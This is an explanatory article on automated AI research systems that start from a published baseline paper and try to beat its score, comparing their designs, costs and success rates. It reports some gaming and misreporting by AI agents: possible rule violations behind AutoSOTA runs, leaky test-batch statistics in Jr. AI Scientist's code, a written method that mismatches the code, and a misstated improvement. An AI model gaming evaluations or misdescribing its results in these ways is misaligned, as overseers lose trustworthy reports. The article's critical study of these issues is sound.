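# Baseline papers as a fixed starting point for measuring improvement in automated research

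## What is a baseline paper, and what does it give an automated research system?

A baseline paper is a published research paper, together with its code, that an automated research system starts from and tries to beat with a higher-scoring method. The system uses a research agent, a language model with tools that proposes ideas, edits code and runs experiments with little human help. Most baseline papers come from machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data. Experiments in this field are programs that usually produce a numerical result, so an agent can carry out a whole study on a computer. Since 2025, several groups have built systems and benchmarks (standard tests) that use baseline papers this way, including Jr. AI Scientist from the University of Tokyo, AutoSOTA from Tsinghua University, and AI4AI-Bench from a group at Einsia.AI and Tsinghua.

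That a single paper can make up a whole assignment has to do with how people in this field argue.

### How machine-learning papers make their case

A typical machine-learning paper proposes a method, such as a new way to train a model, a change to its internal structure, or a better rule for using someone else's trained model. To show that the method works, the researchers pick a task that other groups have already attempted, a public dataset, and a metric, which is a rule that turns the model's behaviour on the data into a number. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of examples the model gets right. Higher accuracy is better, but lower is better for some other metrics, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The direction is easy to mix up. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its system described a change from 0.090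 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a metric where lower is better.

The evidence usually goes in a table, with one row per method and one column per dataset or metric. The earlier methods are the baselines, which the authors hope to outperform. The best published score on a task at a given date is the state of the art, or SOTA. Li, Shao and colleagues' *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes the field as increasingly organised around the pursuit of SOTA, where a method's worth depends on whether it surpasses the strongest existing results as well as on whether the idea is new. Li and colleagues have an interest in this description because they built a system to pursue such results. It seems fair for papers that propose a method, but it leaves out those that contribute a theory, a dataset or a negative result.

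In the original paper, the baselines are the older methods. When an agent is assigned the paper, the baseline it has to beat is the paper's own method, which had the best results in the original table.

A model's high score on its training data may only show that it memorized the examples, so researchers test it on examples it has not seen. Developers also make choices along the way, such as how long to train or which of ten ideas to keep, and if they base those choices on the test score, they fit the method to the test examples. Careful developers therefore make their choices using a separate portion of the data, called validation data, and use a held-out test set only for the final measurement. Many public datasets come already divided into training, validation and test portions.

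A model's score also depends partly on chance, because training usually starts from random values and runs through the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes those random choices, so changing only the seed shows how much the score varies by chance. It is good practice to run several seeds and report the average and the spread, but computing time costs money, so people limit the number of runs. One experiment that Lu and colleagues prepared for their system trained a small language model with three seeds on the works of Shakespeare and with one seed on each of two other text collections.

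A new method often combines several changes. In an ablation study, researchers remove or alter parts of the method one at a time to see which produce the gain. If the score stays as high without a supposedly essential part, the paper's explanation of the gain is doubtful.

### What the agent receives

Researchers who release code and data with a paper provide most of what a follow-up study needs. Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, calls each such release a "self-contained experimental environment" because the code runs, the data are available, and the paper documents the score. He put the PDF of a paper, renamed baseline.pdf, into the working folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He then prompted the agent to choose a metric and a dataset from the paper, reproduce the paper's result, and try to improve on it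 in up to twenty runs, stopping at the first score above the reported one. In April 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at times Opus 4.6, the agent reported success on all eleven papers, which ranged from image segmentation to bioinformatics. Suwannik did not run the code outside the agent's session or audit it line by line, and he asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, give their system a fuller package: the baseline paper's text, its codebase and its LaTeX source (the files used to typeset the PDF). A language model uses the text to list the published method's weaknesses and propose remedies, and the agent edits the code. The system uses the LaTeX source when writing its own paper, since the source contains an exact description of the old method, a bibliography with correct entries, and a survey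 of related work to use as a model.

Miyai and colleagues chose the baseline papers themselves and lightly modified the code so that one script ran the experiment and another drew the plots. They judged it premature to leave this work to an agent, because agents still often fail to reproduce published results. Two of the three papers deal with out-of-distribution detection (recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a model knows), and the third deals with detecting whether a given text was part of a language model's training data. They based their choice on permission from the original authors and modest computing needs. Miyai is also the first author of both papers on out-of-distribution detection, so the people who checked the results on those two knew the baseline unusually well, and other users of such a system may not know theirs as well.

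AutoSOTA has to assemble the package for itself. Li and colleagues write this stage as a function

$$f_{prep}:(\mathcal{P},\mathcal{W})\to(\mathcal{C},\mathcal{D},\mathcal{M},g^*)$$

in which the system starts from a paper $\mathcal{P}$ and the open web $\mathcal{W}$ and has to come back with the code $\mathcal{C}$, the datasets $\mathcal{D}$, any base models $\mathcal{M}$ on which the method builds, and a target $g^*$, the number to beat. None of these is as simple as it sounds. Links to code sit in footnotes or on project pages. The code itself may lack scripts, depend on file locations that exist only on the author's machine, or assume a step of data preparation that nobody wrote down.

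The target is also awkward to define, because a results table may hold dozens of numbers, for several datasets and variants of the method, and somebody has to decide which one counts. Suwannik met this problem in an experiment on pattern mining, the search for recurring combinations in data. On the dataset the agent had selected, an older, classical method did much better than the one the paper proposed, and the agent used the classical method as its point of comparison. That may well have been sensible, but the goal in the prompt was only to surpass the "paper's reported performance", which could refer to either method. A reader who hears that an agent "beat the paper" will probably assume that it beat the paper's own method.

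### The student and the mentor

Miyai and colleagues compare their system, Jr. AI Scientist, to a student who has just joined a research laboratory. A mentor assigns the student one key paper. The student identifies its method's weaknesses, forms a hypothesis about how to improve it, builds the idea into the existing code, runs experiments until the results improve, and writes a paper about it. Jr. AI Scientist follows the same steps. Miyai and colleagues see this as more than a training exercise because improving performance on a known task is a central research goal in many fields.

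By naming the paper, the mentor has already decided that the problem is worth some effort, that a beginner can make progress on it, and that there is an agreed way to measure success. The student and the agent both start with these research judgements already made for them.

The comparison with a student fits the purpose of the task less well. A laboratory has a student extend a key paper so that the student can later do more creative work without one. Miyai and colleagues describe no such later stage for their system, which only extends the paper it is given.

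### Where earlier systems started

Automated research systems did not always start from a baseline paper. Miyai and colleagues compare their system with three earlier ones from 2024 and early 2025. They argue that the earlier systems produced findings without much direction because their goal, "fully automated science", was too ambitious and too vague.

Lu and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities published the first version of The AI Scientist in August 2024. The system started from a template, a small program that reproduced a simple training run, such as training a model on Shakespeare, in a few minutes. It could explore any direction from there, but somebody had to write a new template for every new topic.

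*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, April 2025) removed the template. The system started with a general idea, like one in a grant proposal, checked it against the literature, and wrote the code from scratch. One of three papers it produced scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop, a smaller and less selective meeting attached to a major conference. That paper reported that its proposed technique did not help.

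*AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) took a third approach, giving its system 15 to 20 existing papers along with datasets. The system also received a description of the core research idea on the easier level of the benchmark, but had to find its own direction on the harder level.

Jr. AI Scientist, from November 2025, narrowed the starting point to one baseline paper and its code. The 2024 template was in a sense narrower, since it was a toy example in a single file, written or trimmed for the purpose. The code behind a baseline paper is spread over many files, and a research group used it to obtain a published result. The approach arrived when it did partly because coding agents that could edit such code had only recently become available.

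Some systems still use looser starting points. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the Sakana group's later account, keeps both a mode with a human-written template and one without. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes the loosest start, in which an agent gets one or two sentences naming a research area and forms its own question. AI reviewers rated the agent's papers at or somewhat above the borderline for a workshop and below the standard of a main conference, with low novelty and generality. These ratings have not been calibrated against human decisions, so they carry limited weight. AI reviewers also found only moderate novelty in papers from Jr. AI Scientist, and there is little sign yet that a freer start by itself leads to newer ideas.

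### Raw material and yardstick

A baseline paper can provide the code and text that an agent builds on, and the score used to judge whether the agent has achieved anything. Discussions of automated research often conflate these two uses. One paper can serve both, but a comparison of the systems shows that it doesn't have to.

| System | What the agent builds on | What its result has to stand up against |
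|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v1 (2024) | Template code | The template's scores, supplied in the prompt |
| AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | Code it writes from a general idea | A baseline it builds and tunes itself |
| AI-Researcher (2025) | 15 to 20 papers and related public code | A human-written paper, with language models as judges |
| Jr. AI Scientist (2025) | One baseline paper and its code | The score of the baseline method |
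| AI4AI-Bench (2026) | The code of a research repository | The score of that same code, run again |

The second row shows the risk of letting an agent build its own baseline. The agent may tune it badly, and a badly tuned baseline is easy to beat. Yamada and colleagues included a tuning stage in the 2025 system to make the baseline more robust, but the system still built the baseline itself. AI-Researcher uses different papers for the starting point and the comparison. The agent works from the references, and reviewer models compare its report with a paper that it never sees.

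Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, give the cleanest statement of how the two jobs fit together. Call the original source code $C$ and the agent's edited version $C'$. Running either one produces a model, $a(C)$ or $a(C')$, and a fixed program, the evaluator, applies the final metric $m$ to that model. The scores are

$$s(C) = m(a(C)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(C') = m(a(C')),$$

and the agent has made an improvement if $s(C')$ is better than $s(C)$ in the direction of the metric. The original code $C$ thus enters twice, first as the text that the agent edits and then as a program whose score sets the bar. The hardware, the time limit, the evaluator and the evaluation data are the same for both runs. While it works, the agent can consult only a cheap stand-in for the final measurement, a proxy metric. Chi and colleagues also point out that their bar is not a published figure,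 the number printed in a paper, but a re-run baseline, which they obtained by running the original code again under the conditions that apply to the agent's version.

A baseline paper can serve as a standard of comparison and as a source of methods, and confusing the two roles can lead to misreadings. In Suwannik's experiment on graph machine learning (learning from networks of connected items), the agent raised the accuracy by replacing the paper's method with another. The paper was the standard of comparison, but its method contributed nothing to the winning one, so it would be wrong to call the result an improved version of the paper's algorithm.

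A paper can be good to build on, with clean code and a respectable method, even if other groups have long since published better scores. Beating its method therefore does not by itself establish a state-of-the-art result. AI reviewers at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI authors, criticized papers from an earlier version of Jr. AI Scientist for comparing the new method only with the baseline. Miyai and colleagues agreed, but replied that choosing the right competing methods and reproducing them accurately was beyond current systems.

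### An invented example

Suppose a paper presents a program that sorts photographs of animals by species, and reports an accuracy of 90.0% on a test set of 1,000 photographs. An agent receives the paper and its code, and returns an edited version with an accuracy of 90.6%. The gain is 0.6 percentage points, from 900 correct photographs to 906. The same gain can be reported as 6% fewer errors, which sounds larger.

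Suppose an agent's program scores 90.6%, against a baseline of 90.0%. The baseline figure may be the one printed in the paper, or it may come from running the original code again on the agent's machine. If the paper reports 90.0% but the re-run gives 90.4%, two thirds of the gain disappears. And if another group has already published a method that reaches 93%, both programs are well below the state of the art.

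How the improvement was measured also matters. The agent may have worked all night without access to the 1,000 test photographs, or it may have checked its score on them after every edit. The new version may have trained for as long as the old one, or three times as long.

The number of tries also matters, because the 90.6% could come from the agent's only edit or from the best of fifty. With a different seed, the same program might score 90.1%.

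## How does a system get from a baseline paper to a claimed improvement?

Most ideas for improving on a baseline paper fail, so an automated system has to try many. Four systems that do this are DeepScientist (September 2025), Jr. AI Scientist (November 2025), AutoSOTA (April 2026) and ScientistTwo (September 2026). A system may try ten ideas or more than two hundred for each success it reports, and some need far more human preparation than others.

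### From a weakness in the paper to a program that runs

Jr. AI Scientist is the easiest of the four to follow, because Miyai and colleagues give the limits of each stage and print many of the prompts. Two of its three baseline papers present methods for out-of-distribution detection that build on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. LoCoOp (2023) learns from a few labelled examples, and GL-MCM (2025) needs no training and uses only the names of the known classes. The third paper presents Min-K%++ (2025), the method for detecting training data.

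For each paper, people prepare `baseline.py`, which runs the experiment, and `plot.py`, which makes the plots. The coding agent is instructed not to change either file. A new method has to write its results in the same format as `baseline.py`, so the system can compare the two scores automatically.

The prompt tells the language model (Miyai and colleagues mention OpenAI's o4-mini for this phase) to list limitations of the method that fairly simple code changes could fix with a large effect, and not to focus too much on innovation. The model then proposes ideas one at a time, with its earlier ideas in view so that it tries something different. The prompt also tells the model that a method need not be broadly applicable, because "effectiveness on the given model and dataset is sufficient". These instructions make sense for a laboratory that wants one gain on a small budget, but they also steer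 the system towards modest extensions of the old method, so it is not surprising that AI reviewers later called the results incremental.

The system checks each idea against Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. It looks at papers that cite the baseline paper and papers with similar concepts, and refines the idea if it finds a close match. Miyai and colleagues describe this check as fragile and incomplete, so an idea that passes may still not be new.

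Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, writes the code. The agent can search, read and write files in its working folder, but it cannot run Python. It writes a script, `proposed_method.py`, and the surrounding system runs it after the agent finishes. The agent generally has up to 30 turns for each task.

In Stage 1, the system works on four copies of the code in parallel, which Miyai and colleagues call nodes. If a run produces a results file, the system labels that copy bug-free and passes it on. If all four fail, the next attempts either start again from the baseline code or try to repair a failed copy using its error messages. The stage runs for 12 iterations. The bug-free label only requires the program to run and write its results, so a program that computes the wrong thing without crashing also receives it.

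### Editing until the score is higher

The gain comes from Stage 2. In each trial, the agent proposes a change to the working code and writes it into a new script, which the system runs. The system randomly chooses whether each trial starts from the Stage 1 version or the best version so far. The stage ends when a bug-free version scores above the baseline, or after 50 trials. Stopping at the first success favours versions that got a lucky score.

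After dozens of edits, the code may no longer match the idea the system started with. The paper that Jr. AI Scientist wrote about Min-K%++ describes a processing step that the experiment never used and that exists in the code only as an option. Miyai and colleagues blame the many modifications in Stage 2, which complicate the code and make it harder to describe correctly.

Stage 3 runs the ablation studies. The agent writes a description of the finished method, which a language model uses to plan tests. Some tests vary the method's settings, and others check how much each component contributes. The agent writes these tests as separate scripts so the winning code stays unchanged. The results go into the paper, but the agent does not use them to change the method further.

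Claude Code also writes the paper. It writes the method section first, using the Stage 2 code and the baseline paper's LaTeX source, because an earlier version of the system wrote everything at once and described the method badly. It then produces an outline, the full text and a new survey of related work. The system converts the ablation results into tables automatically, which greatly reduced copying errors. Finally, the agent revises the paper in three rounds, responding to comments on logic, formatting and figures, and to reviews by another language model, GPT-4o.

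Miyai and colleagues generated about ten ideas for each baseline paper to get one that succeeded. People discarded some after reading them, and others failed to beat the baseline. The system also produced six papers per baseline, and an author who knew the baseline well chose one after checking the text, results and code. Miyai and colleagues write that humans were involved only in verifying the outputs. That seems to understate the human role, since people also discarded ideas, and choosing one paper in six affects the quality a reader sees.

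Running costs were low, since a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription was enough for two experiments at a time. The gains were also small. When reviewers of an earlier version complained of limited improvement over the baselines, Miyai and colleagues agreed that the improvement was not substantial.

### Starting from the paper alone

With AutoSOTA, Li and colleagues tried to automate the preparation too. They describe the whole task as a function $\mathcal{F}:\mathcal{P}\to\mathcal{R}^*$, which takes a paper $\mathcal{P}$ and returns a repository $\mathcal{R}^*$, a folder of working code with a better method in it. The system has to meet two conditions on the way:

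$$\operatorname{eval}(\mathcal{R}_{rep}) \approx g^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad \operatorname{eval}(\mathcal{R}^*) > \operatorname{eval}(\mathcal{R}_{rep}).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_{rep}$ is the system's working copy of the original code, and $g^*$ is the target number from the paper. The first condition requires the copy's score to roughly match $g^*$. The second requires the new method to beat the copy's score, which is the re-run baseline.

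AutoSOTA picks a single number from each baseline paper as the target, and Li and colleagues report gains only on that number. One baseline paper compares the moral values of English-speaking societies with those of language models. The target for that paper was a correlation for one moral value, care, and AutoSOTA raised the correlation from 0.4577 to 0.4970.

Eight agents divide the work. AgentResource collects the code, data and models. AgentObjective breaks the replication into a tree of pass-or-fail checks, although the current system mostly uses the ones that test whether the results match. AgentInit sets up the software environment, finds the right commands, and writes connecting code where the repository has gaps.

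Academic code often breaks at this point, and a coding agent can spend hours on the same error. AgentMonitor watches the log from outside and intervenes when the agent repeats steps without making progress, for example when it keeps installing a package that fails. It also stores a map of the code, a list of ideas and a literature report as files, because the history of a long run does not fit in a language model's context window. AgentFix keeps a collection of known repairs and records which ones did not help.

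Once the baseline runs, AgentIdeator uses the code and a literature report from another model to propose at least ten ideas. It labels each one as a change to a parameter, the code or the algorithm. AgentSupervisor applies validity rules and rejects ideas that would make the comparison unfair. AgentScheduler then runs the main loop. In each iteration, the system saves a snapshot, makes one change, runs the evaluation and records the score. If the program crashes and the agent cannot repair it, the system restores the snapshot.

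Such a loop can get stuck on small adjustments, so AutoSOTA requires a structural change after three parameter changes in a row. A structural change that does not help at first gets up to five more iterations before the system drops it. The loop ends when the target metric passes a preset threshold or the system reaches the maximum number of iterations.

One case study covers FR-Spec, a method for making language models generate text faster. It uses speculative decoding, in which a quick procedure drafts the next few tokens (pieces of words) and the full model accepts or rejects them. The released code produced 674.58 tokens per second. The acceptance of drafts looked abnormal, and AutoSOTA traced the problem to a line that reused the wrong data after each check. Removing that line produced most of the gain. Two changes that cut waiting time on the hardware and a small adjustment to the settings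 brought the speed to 765.27 tokens per second, 13.44% above the baseline. The repair is useful to anyone who runs this code, but it is a bug fix, which a reader of the abstract might not expect from the phrase "new SOTA model".

### What lies behind the 105 successes

Li and colleagues report that AutoSOTA surpassed the original method in 105 papers, by nearly 10% on average, and ran for about five hours per paper. Judging its success rate also requires knowing how many papers they tried.

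AutoSOTA's evaluation began with 2,347 recent papers from eight major conferences, all of which proposed a method and had public code. To limit the cost, the researchers tested 745 of these. They then removed 620, either because the system could not install the software or because a single replication took more than four GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). AutoSOTA beat 105 of the remaining 125 papers.

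The system therefore succeeded on 84% of the final set, or 14% of the papers tested. Neither figure is quite fair. Leaving out slow experiments is a reasonable way to save money, and does not show whether the system could have improved them. Failed installations should count against the system, because Li and colleagues present getting from a paper to running code as part of what AutoSOTA does. They do not say how many of the 620 papers dropped out for each reason, so the success rate for the whole job is somewhere between 14% and 84%. The four-hour limit also helps explain how the average run could take only five hours.

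The 20 failures are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues first define them as runs that found no improvement over the original method, but later as cases in which AgentSupervisor failed to detect or prevent rule violations. If the second description is right, these may be improperly obtained scores rather than honest failures, and someone found the violations afterwards. It would then help to know whether the 105 successes went through the same check.

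The average gain is also lower than the headline figure, at 7.5% across the 105 gains in the results table. The paper's own breakdown gives a similar average of about 7.6%, with 64 algorithmic changes averaging 8.82% and the other 41 successes, which changed parameters, averaging 5.67%. A few large gains pull the average above the typical result. The gains range from 0.02% to 63.64%, half are below about 2.7%, and 23 are below 1%.

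A run could apparently count as a success without reaching the system's own threshold. In one run, on a program that plans delivery routes, the baseline's routes were 0.914% worse than the best known, and the threshold was 0.8957%, a 2% smaller gap. If the other thresholds were similar, 40 of the 105 successes did not reach theirs.

### Spending more on the search

In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) run a much larger search. They treat research as a problem in Bayesian optimization, a technique that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment when each one takes a lot of resources. Their system proposes a hypothesis, tests it, analyses the outcome and adds its findings to a memory. It starts with tests that need few resources and runs more thorough ones only on the most promising ideas.

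The search behind *DeepScientist* used more than 20,000 GPU hours. The system generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100 of them. It beat the best human-designed methods on three tasks, by 183.7%, 1.9% and 7.9%. According to Miyai and colleagues, the DeepScientist group counted 21 of the ideas as genuine innovations. That is about one in 240 of the ideas generated and one in 52 of those tested, or roughly 950 GPU hours per innovation.

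Jr. AI Scientist needed only about ten ideas for each success. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to analyzing the baseline's limitations and aiming to find only one idea that worked. Its task was probably also easier, because it only had to beat the method in its baseline paper, which in one case dated from 2023, while DeepScientist was competing with the leading methods of 2025.

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, describe the most recent of the four systems, to which a researcher gives only a scientific problem. In their experiments, however, each problem and its code came from a paper accepted at a major conference, so ScientistTwo also starts from a baseline paper. It ran mainly on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, which are considerably newer than the model behind Jr. AI Scientist.

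ScientistTwo first lists the limitations of the published method, generates ideas, and ranks them by a novelty score. It then tests the top ideas in two steps:

1. On a small part of the benchmark, the system runs the original code again and compares the new method with that re-run baseline. A critic agent rejects the idea, approves it, or sends it back for more engineering. If the idea has not won approval within a fixed number of attempts, the system drops it.
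2. Approved ideas go on to the full benchmark. There the new score has to beat the published state-of-the-art result.

Most ideas fail, and the first step saves computing time by testing them on only a slice of the data. The system has to re-run the baseline for this step because papers rarely report scores for the particular slice it picked. For the full benchmark, it uses the published score. This makes the final comparison less controlled than the first, since the published and new scores may come from different machines and software.

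The system then develops new ideas from the results of the old ones, including the failures, and adds some untried ideas from the original list. It stops after a set number of successes or a maximum number of rounds. If several ideas succeed, it continues with the best one, and choosing it this way tends to exaggerate the gain if the scores are noisy.

Ablation studies play a larger part in ScientistTwo than in Jr. AI Scientist. If an ablation suggests that a component is useless or harmful, ScientistTwo can change the method and test it again, and it keeps the new version only if the results are better. It can also revise the method after writing its paper. Reviewer agents criticize the draft, other agents run extra experiments in response, and a final review can send the method back for more work.

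Nam and colleagues report that ScientistTwo improved on 86 of 107 papers, or 80.4%. The average gain was 25.2% and the median was 7.7%, so a minority of large gains accounts for much of the average, as with AutoSOTA. They obtained these percentages by having Gemini 3.6 Flash read the main results tables ten times and averaging its readings.

The choice of papers somewhat inflates the success rate. Of the 107 papers, 38 come from the NeurIPS 2025 conference and 5 from ICLR 2026, and all 43 also appear in AutoSOTA's table of successes. AutoSOTA had therefore already screened these papers for cost and installation and found room for improvement in them. ScientistTwo succeeded on 37 of the 43, or 86%. On the other 64 papers, which were ICML 2026 spotlights, it succeeded on 49, or 77%. This rate is still high, and it is the better guide to how the system performs on papers that no similar system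 is known to have improved.

The overlap allows a rough comparison between the two systems. On the 33 NeurIPS papers that both improved, ScientistTwo's average gain was 13.9% and AutoSOTA's was 8.5%. On the four ICLR papers, AutoSOTA did better, with 7.2% against 3.8%. Nam and colleagues suggest that ScientistTwo's general advantage comes from proposing new methods, while AutoSOTA mostly adjusts existing ones. This explanation doesn't fit the ICLR results well, because AutoSOTA did better there with changes that Nam and colleagues themselves describe as edits of a few lines at most. The two systems also measured different things, since AutoSOTA worked on one metric per paper and ScientistTwo on several datasets and metrics.

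Results from samples this small can change a lot with the choice of model. Nam and colleagues repeated the five ICLR tasks with a different coding agent, Antigravity, running Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded on three papers instead of four, but the average gain rose from 3.8% to 16.7%.

A run of ScientistTwo takes about two and a half days and costs $3,765 on average, including language models and rented computers. These figures come from 33 NeurIPS problems. ScientistTwo tried 38 and succeeded on 33, so the cost of the failures is probably not included.

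In one case, Nam and colleagues also gave ScientistTwo its own result as the next baseline. The original paper presented a faster way to update tokenization (the splitting of text into pieces for a language model) as new text arrives. ScientistTwo improved on the human method by 10.9%, then on its own first method by 9.6%, and then on its second by 8.2%. This is a single example with shrinking gains, but it shows that the same procedure can continue without a new human paper each time.

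### Counting ideas and counting papers

The table sets the four systems side by side.

| | Jr. AI Scientist | AutoSOTA | DeepScientist | ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One paper with its LaTeX source and prepared code | One paper; the system finds the code and data | Leading methods on three tasks | Problem and code from one accepted paper |
| Stopping rule | First version above the baseline, or 50 trials | Preset threshold, or a maximum number of iterations | Search over month-long timelines | Set number of successful ideas, or a maximum number of rounds |
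| Comparison used | Score of the baseline method | Re-run baseline, on one metric | Best human-designed methods | Re-run baseline on a subset, then the published figure on the full benchmark |
| Attempts | 3 papers, about 10 ideas each | 125 papers, left over from 745 tested | About 5,000 ideas, of which about 1,100 tested | 107 papers |
| Successes | 1 idea for each paper | 105 papers | 21 ideas | 86 papers |
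| Reported cost | $200 a month for two experiments at a time | About 5 hours per paper | Over 20,000 GPU hours in total | About 2.5 days and $3,765 per paper |
| Human steps | Choosing papers, preparing code, discarding some ideas, picking one paper in six | Setting the filters and the validity rules | Choosing the tasks | Choosing the papers |

The success rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because AutoSOTA's 84% is a percentage of papers and DeepScientist's rate of less than 1% is a percentage of ideas. A system can try many ideas on one paper.

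Suppose that each idea has a probability $p$ of beating the baseline, and that the ideas succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of $n$ ideas works is then

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each idea succeeds with probability $p=0.1$, roughly the rate for Jr. AI Scientist, ten ideas give a 65% chance of at least one success on a paper. At DeepScientist's rate of 21 successes in about 1,100 tests, a system would need about 84 tests per paper for an 80% chance. These figures assume that ideas succeed independently, but later ideas build on earlier results, and some papers leave more room for improvement than others. Even so, a system with mediocre ideas can match the success rate per paper of a system with much better ideas if it has a large enough budget to test more of them.

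## Why does a fixed starting point make the result easier to assess?

When an agent edits the code of a baseline paper, the original code can serve as the experimental control. If both versions run on the same hardware and data, with the same time limit and evaluator, any difference in score beyond chance must come from the edit.

### What equal conditions remove

Write $s_k(C)$ for the score of code $C$ under conditions $k$, which include the hardware, the data, the budget and the evaluator. If the original authors measured their method under conditions $k$ and the agent's version runs under conditions $k'$, the apparent gain has two parts:

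$$s_{k'}(C')-s_k(C)=\big[s_{k'}(C')-s_{k'}(C)\big]+\big[s_{k'}(C)-s_k(C)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the edit, and the second is the effect of moving the old code to a new machine or evaluator. The agent deserves no credit for the second. In the invented example of the animal photographs, the re-run raised the baseline from 90.0% to 90.4%, so 0.4 points of the apparent 0.6-point gain came from the change of conditions and only 0.2 from the edit. If both versions run under the same conditions, the second bracket differs from zero only by chance.

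A comparison with the baseline measures the effect of the agent's edit as a whole. If the agent has rewritten the training procedure and also fixed a bug, the comparison can't show which of the two helped. The result also holds only for the conditions tested, and the same edit might do nothing on another dataset.

### Four hours to edit, twelve hours to run

AI4AI-Bench follows this design closely. Chi and colleagues chose ten research repositories, each with a training algorithm that its authors use in practice, a fixed starting model, and a final metric that takes at most half a day to recompute on one GPU. The agent works in one repository for four hours on a single Nvidia B300 data-centre GPU. It may rewrite any of the training code, run its own experiments, and check a proxy metric any number of times.

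The agent stops after four hours. Its source code is kept, but any trained models, notes and saved results are discarded. The benchmark's software then applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the repository and runs the code from scratch for up to twelve hours. One lucky training run is therefore not enough, and the agent has to deliver a procedure that works again without its help.

An evaluator that the agent cannot access then scores the last three checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and the best score counts. The original code runs on the same hardware with the same twelve hours, and its checkpoints are scored the same way. Two of the ten original methods involve no training, so their code runs once.

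Chi and colleagues call the boundary between what the agent can measure and what decides its score the "load-bearing property of the whole design". They write in their introduction that the data behind the final score are never available during the four hours, but they qualify this in describing the protocol. On some tasks, the proxy that the agent can measure uses part of the final evaluation data, because the full evaluation would take too long to serve as a proxy. In the task on reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer, the agent can see 512 of the 2,985 pairs in the final test. In the task on averaging image models, the proxy uses 2,000 of the final 10,000 images. Other tasks separate the proxy from the final evaluation more fully. For example, an agent that trains a small model on mathematics checks its progress on a collection called MATH-500, but is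 scored on the 2024 and 2025 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The protocol prevents an agent from scoring its work on the final metric, but the agent could still fit its method to the examples it sees. On the image task, such fitting probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In the results from August 2026, the most common final accuracy was 69.4%, against 68.6% for the original code, a difference of 80 images in 10,000. An edit that helped only on the 2,000 visible images would have to raise accuracy on them by four percentage points to produce that difference. One agent recorded its results on the visible images, and its best method raised accuracy on them by 1.45 points.

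Two versions of the code with the same time budget may still train for different lengths of time. In one task, a language model learns to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The original training code uses only about 46 minutes of its twelve-hour budget, but the agent's instructions call for a long-running version that makes good use of the time. A higher score would still come from the agent's edit, since the length of training is part of the code, but it may show only that longer training helps. Running the original code for longer, with no other change, would test that explanation.

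### Other things to hold fixed

*FML-bench* (2026) compares the search strategies of research agents, so all the agents use the same software for editing code and running experiments. Each task starts from an established method in a public codebase, with a list of files that the agent may edit. A full run has 100 steps. Each use of the validation command counts as one step, which allows unlimited reasoning between steps. At the end, the software picks the version with the best validation score and tests it once on held-out data.

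*RSIBench-Data* (2026) concerns the choice of training data. The agent submits data and a few permitted settings, while the model, the training interface, the evaluation services and the budget per run stay the same. Because the settings can also vary, a gain may not come from the data alone.

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) take the code released with a paper, delete the part that implements the paper's contribution, and ask the agent to write a replacement that beats the deleted code, which serves as the reference. They made 47 of their 48 tasks from published code, in fields that include databases, security and robotics, so the approach also works outside machine learning.

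The comparison is controlled because the agent's code and the paper's code run in the same repository on the same workloads. The agent can't win by slightly adjusting the paper's solution, since the repository no longer contains it. The agent also has no internet access, so it can't download the original, although its underlying model may have seen the code in training.

The agent has five hours and can submit patches (sets of edits) at any time. A separate program, the judge, scores each patch on a development set of workloads. The evaluator, the reference code and a held-out set of workloads stay with the judge. The agent must name one final patch, and passes only if that patch beats the reference on every metric and every held-out workload. In October 2026, the best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 58% of its runs.

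### Goals and readable changes

A baseline paper also gives the agent a definite goal, which Miyai and colleagues argue provides a clear direction to optimize in. Failure is easier to recognise too, because the agent has either beaten the baseline's score or it hasn't. An agent with an open-ended project can turn a failed idea into a paper about the failure, as AI Scientist-v2 did in its workshop paper, and this can be perfectly good science.

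The agent's changes are also easy to find. Jr. AI Scientist keeps an untouched copy of the baseline code next to the working copy, and AutoSOTA labels and saves the original before its first edit. *FML-bench* (2025) defines every modification relative to a snapshot of the original code. A person checking the result can then read just the lines that differ. In AI4AI-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models edited a median of 18 lines at the lowest reasoning setting and 246 at the highest, which is still manageable to read.

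Reading the changes can reveal things the score doesn't show. One FrontierCS 2 task concerns private information retrieval, in which a client looks up an entry in a database without the server learning which one. In the authors' code, every reply includes one extra value for each group of entries. The client needs only one of these values, but requesting it alone would reveal the client's previous lookup to the server.

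An agent running Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all these values with two checksums, a technique from disk storage. Two are enough because the client's copy can differ from the server's in at most two groups, and the client knows which ones. This saved far more data per lookup than any other passing solution. But every pass counts the same regardless of how much data it saves, and GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher final score with a much smaller saving. Mang and colleagues found the idea only by reading the patches.

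Experts on a baseline paper can also spot mistakes that other people would miss. While trying to improve GL-MCM, Jr. AI Scientist often wrote code that adjusted the scores using statistics from each batch of images processed together. In the usual test code for this problem, a batch contains either only known classes or only unknown ones, so the statistics help reveal the correct answer. Miyai and colleagues write that human experts recognise this error immediately.

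A controlled comparison would not have revealed this error, because the test procedure was the same and the edit did raise the score. But the higher score no longer meant the method was better at recognising unknown classes.

### Judging systems by reviews

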